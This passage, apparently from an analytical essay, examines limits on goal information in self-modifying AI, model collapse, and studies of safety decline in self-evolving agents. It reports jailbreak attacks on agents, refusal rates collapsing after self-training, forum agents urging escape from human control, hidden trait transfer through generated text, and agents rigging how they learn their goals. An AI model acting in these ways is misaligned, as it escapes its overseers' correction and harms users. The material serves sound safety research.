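The assumption in step 3 covers only the rounds in which A is missing. In other rounds, A may by chance be more common in the sample than in the model, and training then makes it more common in the next model. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of 1,000 outputs, and one output in 1,000 shows A at the start. After 20 rounds, there is about a 91% chance that A has disappeared. In the other 9% of cases, A is on average about 11 times as common as it was at the start, so its expected frequency averaged over all cases is still one in 1,000.

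The same calculation applies to unsafe behaviour. If a model rarely produces unsafe outputs, sampling will usually eliminate those too, even though the expected share of safe outputs stays the same. D(π*‖P_t) can still rise because it also measures lost variety among safe outputs. A model that refused every harmful request in the same words could be far from π* without being any less safe. The argument is more worrying for rare situations that call for a particular response, since a model could lose the right response to an unusual emergency while its everyday behaviour stayed the same.

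The trilemma's proponents also appeal to thermodynamics, describing safety as an ordered state that needs a continual supply of energy in the form of human oversight. But error correction needs only electrical power, which an isolated computer still has. One remedy they propose is to return the system to a saved checkpoint whenever it drifts too far. This requires no outside input if the checkpoint was in memory from the start.

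The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats the trilemma as a design constraint rather than a universal law. That seems right, because the result depends on how the system samples and updates as well as on its isolation.

### Copying, collapse and original data

Zenil and colleagues consider the simplest closed loop, in which a new model R learns to imitate the outputs of the current model Q. The expected training loss is

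H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the current model's outputs. Only the second term depends on R, and it is smallest, at zero, when R = Q. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the loop therefore returns the same model forever. It loses nothing, but it doesn't improve either. Zenil and colleagues conclude that matching one's own output is not a form of improvement. If the model does change, the cause must be sampling noise, imperfect training or some further objective, and noise has no tendency to make a model better.

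They also calculate how fast sampling noise reduces variety. Let V be the probability that two randomly chosen outputs are of different kinds. If each model reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous model, V falls on average by 1/N of its current value each round. With 1,000 samples, V falls by about 2% after 20 rounds and by half after 693.

Researchers call the resulting damage "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, describes an early stage in which rare outputs vanish and a late stage in which the model produces only a narrow range of outputs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for Gaussian models if each generation's synthetic data completely replaces the data before it.

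Keeping the original data can change the outcome, as a simple case shows. Suppose the model is just an estimate of the average temperature that tenants want, based on n measurements, and the estimate has variance v. In each generation, the machine produces n artificial measurements scattered around its latest estimate. If it throws the older data away, each generation adds another v, so the variance after 100 generations is 100v. If it keeps everything, the newest batch is only 1/G of the data in generation G, and its noise adds only v/G². The total is

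v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds vπ²/6, or about 1.64v.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a broad class of statistical models. The damage stays limited even though the original data's share of the total shrinks towards zero. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves for linear models that the error stays below a fairly small constant when data accumulate, but grows without limit when new data replace the old.

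Original data that were in the sealed machine's memory when the case closed are not outside input, so a closed system can avoid this kind of collapse by never deleting them. The system in the trilemma's sampling argument can't avoid it, because it trains only on samples from its latest model.

*Context Collapse* also reports strong model collapse, in which even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the other theorems because *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as error that grows without limit, and error can stop shrinking without growing. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses that a lasting share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but hasn't been shown to be necessary.

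### The trilemma's experiments

The trilemma's proponents tested two self-training designs for 20 rounds, using agents built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One design used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A questioner wrote problems, a solver trained on them, and the questioner then trained on the solver's results. In the other design, agents discussed a topic and stored a summary in memory for later rounds.

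After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, adding text optimized to get past a model's refusals. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, and the researchers scored the answers' harmfulness from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They also measured truthfulness with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance.

Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness fell. With shared memory, resistance to attacks declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents' summaries repeated and reinforced each other's errors.

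These results are evidence that safety can decline during self-training, but weak evidence for the trilemma. The agents already gave quite harmful answers under attack at the start, so the scores are a poor guide to how they behave with ordinary users. The experiments compared two isolated designs and included no version that received outside data. The sampling argument also concerns a model that imitates its own outputs, whereas these agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that earn more reward. That can push safety in either direction much faster than sampling noise.

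The published versions of both designs receive outside input. The reinforcement learning design follows *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which trained search agents without human-written questions or answers but gave them an external search engine. Its questioner earns the most when exactly one of the solver's attempts succeeds, and earns no difficulty reward if all succeed or all fail. The memory design follows *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose agent writes down general principles from its successes and failures but also searches an external knowledge base, practises on existing question sets and earns reward for matching the correct answers. The trilemma's proponents describe their own versions as isolated, so they presumably removed these sources.

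### Was Moltbook a closed system?

The trilemma's proponents also cite Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, and describe it as a closed community. Agents there founded a joke religion called Crustafarianism, and others wrote doctrine for it. An account called WinWard urged AI systems to break free of human control, and other agents agreed. The proponents attribute such episodes to the lack of human feedback.

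Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, was open to human input. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write the files that define each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. The agents' software normally runs them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% looked human-influenced. The first account to post about Crustafarianism posted irregularly. WinWard was one of four accounts that posted roughly a third of all comments. When more than one of the four commented on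 the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that someone was running them with a script.

Timing is an imperfect guide to any single agent, and Li's main check on the method has a weakness. After a 44-hour shutdown, irregular accounts made up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours. Li says this is because every agent needed its operator to log in again, and the most involved operators noticed first. But Li also found an unusually high share of regular accounts over the next few days. Li says these accounts didn't need a manual restart, which contradicts the first explanation. Even without this method, the human-written files and the security flaw are reason enough not to call Moltbook closed.

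Some agents on Moltbook have permission to edit their own personality file, SOUL.md, and so resemble a machine that rewrites its own goal. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on this file and much less on how other agents react. In some documented cases, agents that could edit the file drifted in personality or became hostile. But these agents were also reading a forum full of human input, so the cases don't show what they would have done in isolation.

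### Safety in other self-evolving agents

Other experiments have found larger declines in safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a single model learns by solving coding problems that it writes itself. This is close to a closed system, because the problems come from the model and a fixed program can check the answers. All of the tested models became less safe, and when Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps, safety fell gradually throughout.

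Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent collect lessons from earlier tasks without changing its model. The tasks were real software problems, so the agent had plenty of outside input. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measured safety before and after self-training in three small models. The table shows both sets of results.

| System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B with lessons in memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
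| Qwen3-4B after self-training | Safety score | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B after self-training | Safety score | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B after self-training | Safety score | 96.2% | 72.1% |

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* then tested a way to prevent the decline. Before self-training, the researchers identified the part of each model that produces refusals, which made up 1.2% to 1.8% of the features they examined. During training, they penalized changes to how this part worked. Safety stayed above 95% in all three models, and the models' abilities improved as much as they did without the penalty. The method also worked when the models trained with Absolute Zero.

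This is strong evidence that isolation does not make a decline inevitable. The protected part comes from the starting model, so protecting it adds no information about human values during the run. The result covers only small models and limited training, but it is what one would expect if the models lose safety because nothing in their training preserves it.

Outside input doesn't necessarily help, either. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe over as many as 800 steps even when they learned only from harmless tasks. The main cause was experience that emphasized carrying out instructions. Learning only from completed tasks does little to reinforce refusals. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents under pressure from users and their environment. In 514 cases, only the self-evolved version of an agent failed a safety test, while in 242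 cases only the unmodified version did.

Many of these studies can't separate the effect of self-modification from that of the particular tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends testing for drift with harmless tasks and fixed safety tests, and recording which updates the system accepted, rejected or did not have available. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether safety fell because of how the system selected its updates.

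### Whether traits grow or fade

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a trait over successive generations of models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it makes no further difference.) They first trained a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity. The model then answered a set of questions, and they trained a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. They repeated this for several cycles, so only the generated text carried the trait forward.

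A judge model scored each trait's strength out of 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later. Most traits stayed about the same or faded. When Roe and colleagues used free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in setup and to chance. With 24 initial examples, superstitious optimism grew when the model produced 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. None of ten repeats of one such run, from the same starting model but with different random choices, reproduced the growth, while five of ten did for flattery. When traits grew this way, the models usually became less coherent, and the optimistic one ended up producing mostly emojis.

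Larger samples helped preserve traits, in one case for at least 20 cycles, as one would expect if sampling noise causes some of the loss. Losing information about a trait doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Each cycle starts from the initial model, so as a trait fades, the model's behaviour moves back towards the original, which is an improvement if the trait was contempt for humanity.

Results differed with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, then continued training the latest model. Traits grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme level, and the models often remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the initial model.

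This illustrates how far values can change within the information limits. The rule "become more like your latest self and less like your original self" takes very few bits to specify, but repeating it can turn mild optimism into extreme optimism. After the initial examples, the process needed only a fixed set of questions, so it could run inside a sealed machine. The judge measured the trait but didn't influence the training. However, Roe and colleagues used only 12 test questions per trait and much less data than AI companies do, so traits might behave differently in large-scale training.

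### Traits hidden in generated data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Researchers discovered this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The experimenters keep only the properly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student never receives the instruction, but sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

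Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect with ordinary language. Their teacher model was instructed to love a particular animal while it paraphrased text. Training the student on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference could rise even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Neither result violates the data processing inequality. The student can't learn more about the teacher's preference than the data contain, but the data can contain it in a form that a human reader wouldn't notice. Specifying one of 16 animals takes only four bits, which 10,000 lists of numbers can easily hold. The models also only passed on the preference, which originally came from a person's instruction to the teacher.

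Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustments to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of adjustments and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that the student received. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested with no instructions.

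Subliminal learning may therefore be an unreliable way for values to persist from one generation of models to the next. But Nief and colleagues tested number lists, and their result may not apply to paraphrases, which are closer to the text that models generate for their successors. If paraphrases carry traits reliably, checking the meaning of generated text won't be enough to keep an unwanted trait out of the next model.

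## What outside input adds and whether it removes the limits

A heating computer needs a thermometer, and useful agents in general observe their surroundings, act on them and see the results. They can also leave notes outside their own memory to read later. A theorem about systems that receive no data covers none of these agents. The right input can also make a short program behave like a program of any complexity. An interpreter does this by running whatever program it receives as data. If every self-modifying AI that people deploy has a camera or a network connection, the limits on sealed machines seem true but irrelevant.

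The objection is right that such an agent can gain more than 40 bits per billion rewrites. But a bound of the same form still holds if the input is added as an extra term.

### A bound that counts the input

Let x_1 to x_t be the data that arrive at each step, so that a step becomes S_(t+1) = f(S_t, x_(t+1)). A program can print S_t if it has S_0, the program for f, the list of inputs and the number of steps. Therefore

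K(S_t) ≤ K(S_0) + K(x_1…x_t) + K(t) + c.

This is a short derivation by the same method as the closed bound, which returns if every input is blank. It holds even when the agent's own actions caused the inputs, because the program only has to read them off the list. Levin's inequality gives the matching bound for goal information:

I(S_t:U*) ≤ I(⟨S_0, x_1…x_t⟩:U*) + K(t) + c.

Apart from the small terms, the agent can't hold more information about U* than its starting state and its inputs jointly contain.

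Outside input allows a much larger gain in complexity. A sealed machine could gain at most 101 bits over the age of the universe, while a video stream of 5 million bits a second delivers that many in about 20 microseconds. After ten seconds, the machine has received 50 million bits. If most of them are hard to compress further, the bound no longer rules out any goal that a designer might write down.

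An agent's notes count as input only where someone else has changed them. If the computer writes a file to a shared disk and later reads it back unchanged, it has received nothing it didn't compute itself, so the disk is extra memory and belongs to S_t. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of language model agents whose behaviour drifts although nobody retrains them, and calls the feedback through their shared memory a form of implicit self-modification. Treating a model's weights as its whole state would miss this change.

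### Relevant and irrelevant input

Outside input can raise the bound on complexity whatever it is about, but it can raise the bound on goal information only if it is informative about the goal. For example, a million bits of weather readings can raise K(S_t) by about a million bits without providing any information about what the tenants of the 1,000 rooms want.

| Already in memory | Input | Size of input | Goal information gained | Rooms right, before and after |
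|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 degrees everywhere | Weather readings | 1,000,000 bits | about 0 | 500, 500 |
| 22 degrees everywhere | The door cards | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 500, 1,000 |
| A random list (in use) and the wishes | "Use the other list" | 1 bit | at most 1 bit | 500, 1,000 |
| 22 degrees everywhere and a random key | The wishes, encrypted with that key | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 500, 1,000 |
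| 22 degrees everywhere, no key | The same encrypted message | 1,000 bits | about 0 | 500, 500 |

One bit of outside input can double the number of comfortable tenants because the machine already had their wishes in memory. The opposite bit could do as much harm if the machine was already using the right list.

The encryption reverses each wish whose matching bit in a random 1,000-bit key is 1. The message and the key each look like coin tosses on their own, but together they determine every wish. So nobody can judge whether an input is relevant without knowing what the machine already has.

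Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that a controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most the amount it could have removed without observing, plus the mutual information it gains by observing. Take a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the controller can't make "off" any more likely than "on". If it observes the switch's position, which is one bit of information, it can always turn the switch off.

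The same is true of the heating computer and its errors. Whatever it writes over its list only changes which rooms are wrong, so each bit it receives about the errors removes at most one bit of uncertainty about them. This also sets a minimum rate of input if the machine is supposed to follow the tenants' current wishes. If one randomly chosen tenant changes their mind each day, the machine needs log 1,000, or about 10 bits, of new information a day to keep up. Error correction can't replace this input, because the stored list is intact but out of date.

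*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews the data-rate theorem, a similar result for unstable physical systems. For a linear system without noise, the minimum feedback rate for stability is the sum of the logarithms of its unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which its deviations grow at each step. If one deviation doubles and another quadruples, the controller needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. The theorem applies to goals only by analogy, since nobody has shown that goal drift follows such equations.

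People usually supply information about their values more slowly than a camera supplies pixels. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first compresses what they truly want into a judgement, then turns the judgement into an answer. By the data processing inequality, the answer carries no more information about what they want than the narrower stage lets through. If there are M equally likely goals, each action suits exactly one of them, and the channel carries C bits, the chance of acting on the wrong goal is at least

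1 − (C + 1)/log M.

With 1,024 possible goals and 4 bits of feedback, the learner is wrong at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels can't overcome this limit. This follows in the model because it allows only one piece of feedback for each new target. But people can answer many questions about a fixed goal such as U*, and a thousand one-bit answers can specify all 1,000 wishes. More questions keep helping until they cover everything people can judge about their own values.

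### Indirect goals and the rule for reading observations

An agent with senses doesn't need a detailed goal at the start. Its makers can give it the short rule "match the cards" and let a camera supply the other 1,000 bits. The complexity of value thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, is compatible with such goals because it rules out only a "simple and non-meta solution" for AI preferences.

Reading the cards changes the machine's settings but not its rule, just as decrypting a stored list does. If a tenant later changes a card from 18 to 22, the resulting change in the machine's setting isn't value drift either.

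But some rule has to determine which observations count, because a child may have written one card, a neighbour may have swapped two others, and a tenant with 18 on their card may turn the radiator up every evening. For human values in general, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rationally they pursue it. They apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, without such assumptions, whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

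The learner can't get all these assumptions from observation, because it would need a rule for interpreting the observations. Its designers could send the rule later, but the learner must already contain an instruction to obey such messages. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and infer that humans must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Nobody knows how many bits these assumptions take. They may be far shorter than a full description of human values, in which case outside input greatly reduces what the designers have to write.

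More data doesn't correct a wrong rule for interpreting it. A machine programmed to treat people's choices as always the opposite of what they want will read 1,000 cards correctly and still make every tenant uncomfortable.

### Agents that influence what they learn

An agent that learns its goal while acting can influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that considers two goals equally likely to be correct: baking cakes and causing deaths. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is correct.

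A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its current 50/50 mixture of goals. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability, for an average score of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

The remedy is to score each outcome by the goal that would be correct in that case. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks. But the problem returns if the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake and a score of 1, while staying uncertain would still allow three deaths and a score of 1.5.

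Armstrong's condition for preventing this is "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal later must equal the probability it gives that goal now. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already value cake. The condition must also hold given any fact. Otherwise an agent might avoid learning that the correct goal is whichever one is harder to achieve, even though learning this would leave both goals equally likely. Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the full condition.

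His other design makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When an authorized signal replaces goal u with goal v, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u),

plus a constant from earlier changes. The middle term is the score it expects from v if the change goes through, and the last is the score it would have expected from u if the signal had failed. An agent that expected 90 from u and expects 40 from v receives 50 as compensation, so it has no reason to block the signal or to seek it. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. And it may have no motive to preserve the mechanism that updates its goals, or to include that mechanism in other agents it builds.

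*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change its average outcome, and uninfluenceable if the learned goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal should be to win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal it will receive. Each goal keeps a probability of one half, but the agent chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

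Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated robot in a small grid. It could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. The standard robot adopted the career recommended by the first parent it asked, or valued an equal mixture of the two careers if it asked neither. A "counterfactual" robot had the goal its mother would have given it if it had gone straight to her. They scored the robots on the assumption that the mother's answer was correct.

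| What the robot expects | What the standard robot does | Its score | Score of the counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits its mother first, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks its father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

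In the first two cases the robot already knows what each parent will say, so their answers give it no information. Its final goal still depends on whom it asks. An open system can therefore change its goal through a conversation it could have computed in advance.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximize the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a new message. But the designers have to define such counterfactuals, along with terms like "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle much of it in advance, which means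 specifying more in S_0.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations can influence the agent, and empowerment as how much the agent can influence its future observations. It proves that the two are in tension. The robot in the first two cases is an extreme example because it learns nothing from answers it selects itself.

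### How much correction offsets drift

Even honest and relevant input has to outweigh whatever error the system starts with. Zenil and colleagues model this with a fixed reference distribution P and the system's current distribution Q_t. Each update mixes in a share a_t of the reference:

Q_(t+1) = a_t P + (1 − a_t) Q_t.

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a_t. After t steps, the share of the initial error that remains is the product

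(1 − a_0)(1 − a_1)…(1 − a_(t−1)).

Three schedules give very different results:

| Share of reference mixed in at step s | Error left after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(s+2) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(s+2)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

For the schedule 1/(s+2), the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … cancels to 1/(t+1), so the error tends to zero even though the corrections shrink towards nothing. For 1/(s+2)², the product is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which approaches one half. On that schedule, if the heating computer initially estimates that 90% of tenants want 22 degrees when only 50% do, its estimate will always be at least 20 percentage points too high. If no share equals 1, the error tends to zero if and only if the shares add up to infinity.

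If the system estimates each new distribution from a finite sample, it also needs enough samples to keep noise small compared with the correction. Zenil and colleagues show that N_t samples at step t suffice if the shares a_t add up to infinity and N_t × a_t grows without limit. For the schedule a_t = 1/(t+2), (t+2)² samples at step t are enough.

These results concern an error present at the start. Continuing drift is harder to offset. Suppose the model also adds 0.1 percentage points of error at each step, always in the same direction. With a constant correction of 1%, the error settles at 0.1/0.01 = 10 points, where correction balances drift. With corrections of 1/(s+2), the part due to drift grows by about 0.05 points per step and reaches about 50 points after 1,000 steps. A schedule that fully removes the initial error can therefore fail against even slow, steady drift. Drift in random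 directions would partly cancel out and add less error.

The share a_t measures how much the input changes the system, not how much input arrives. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying agent could come to treat any disagreement with its own predictions as noise, though it does not measure this happening. Feedback would keep arriving, but a_t would be close to zero. The agent might still pass familiar tests, so a better test is whether new evidence would change its beliefs.

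Input can also pull a system away from its intended goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily broke instructions that went against values they seemed to hold strongly, such as security and privacy, but mostly resisted pressure to break instructions that agreed with those values. They tended to break instructions more often as they met repeated arguments for doing so. In the mixture model, such input corrects the system towards the wrong P.

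Zenil and colleagues also count proof checkers and fixed rules as sources of correction, since they can reject a mistake without supplying new data. That works for mathematics, where a proof checker can run without outside input, but a proof checker contains no information about which temperature a tenant prefers.

### Redrawing the boundary

Defenders of the closed-system limits can reply that every open system is part of a larger closed one. Touchette and Lloyd use this idea in their proof, adding variables until the system, the controller and the environment form a closed whole. The added variables need not correspond to anything physical.

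Let W_t be the state of the entire world, including the machine and the building. If fixed deterministic laws turn each state into the next, then K(W_t) ≤ K(W_0) + K(t) + c, so the bound for a closed system applies to the world as a whole. But the tenants are part of this world, which contains their wishes from the moment they write the cards. A limit on how much information the world can gain about those wishes therefore doesn't stop them from reaching the machine.

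The bound also barely constrains the machine's complexity, since a part can be far more complex than the whole, like one mind in the simulated civilisation. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, suggests that this is true of the universe. If it began in a simple state and follows short laws, a short program can compute its present state. Tegmark assumes that quantum mechanics applies without exception, so this state includes every outcome of every quantum measurement. When an experimenter measures 1,000 atoms that are each equally likely to point up or down, a short program can describe all the possible records together, but describing the record in one particular notebook takes about 1,000 bits.

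*Is the Universe Really So Simple?* objects that science deals with the information observers find in a single branch of this total state. The heating computer is also in a single branch, so even if Tegmark is right that the total state has low complexity, that sets no useful limit on the computer's list.

Redrawing the boundary is more useful when the larger system still excludes the tenants. A thousand computers that exchange messages only with each other form one closed system. Any of them can receive information that another already had, but together they can't gain more than a few bits about the tenants. The isolated agent societies in the trilemma experiments were meant to have this structure.

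### Where the closed-system results still apply

A system can also be closed with respect to one subject and open with respect to others. If the heating computer receives weather reports from which it can learn nothing about the tenants, even by combining them with what it has in memory, its goal information has the same limit as a sealed machine's. For AI systems, it is therefore more useful to ask whether any input bears on the goal in question than whether the system has an internet connection.

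In practice, a company might record 100,000 human choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model against that reward model without consulting anyone again. Each choice carries at most one bit, so the choices can contribute at most 100,000 bits about people's preferences beyond what the starting models and the answer pairs already contained, however long the second stage lasts.

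*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) concludes that systems that train against their own evaluator need new human data, stronger teachers or better verifiers to keep improving. It assumes that the evaluator's scores match the true goal less and less as the system learns to exploit them, and that larger updates speed up this decline. The paper models the decline only heuristically, and the information limits don't imply it.

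The limits also apply between observations. A machine that rewrites itself a billion times a second, and whose camera takes 30 pictures a second, completes about 33 million rewrites between pictures. In that time it can gain at most about 34 bits of goal information, plus the constant. It can also reverse its goal or change the rule that decides which observations count. The next picture of the door cards can correct the settings if that rule survives, but it will have no effect if a rewrite has made the machine treat the cards as noise.
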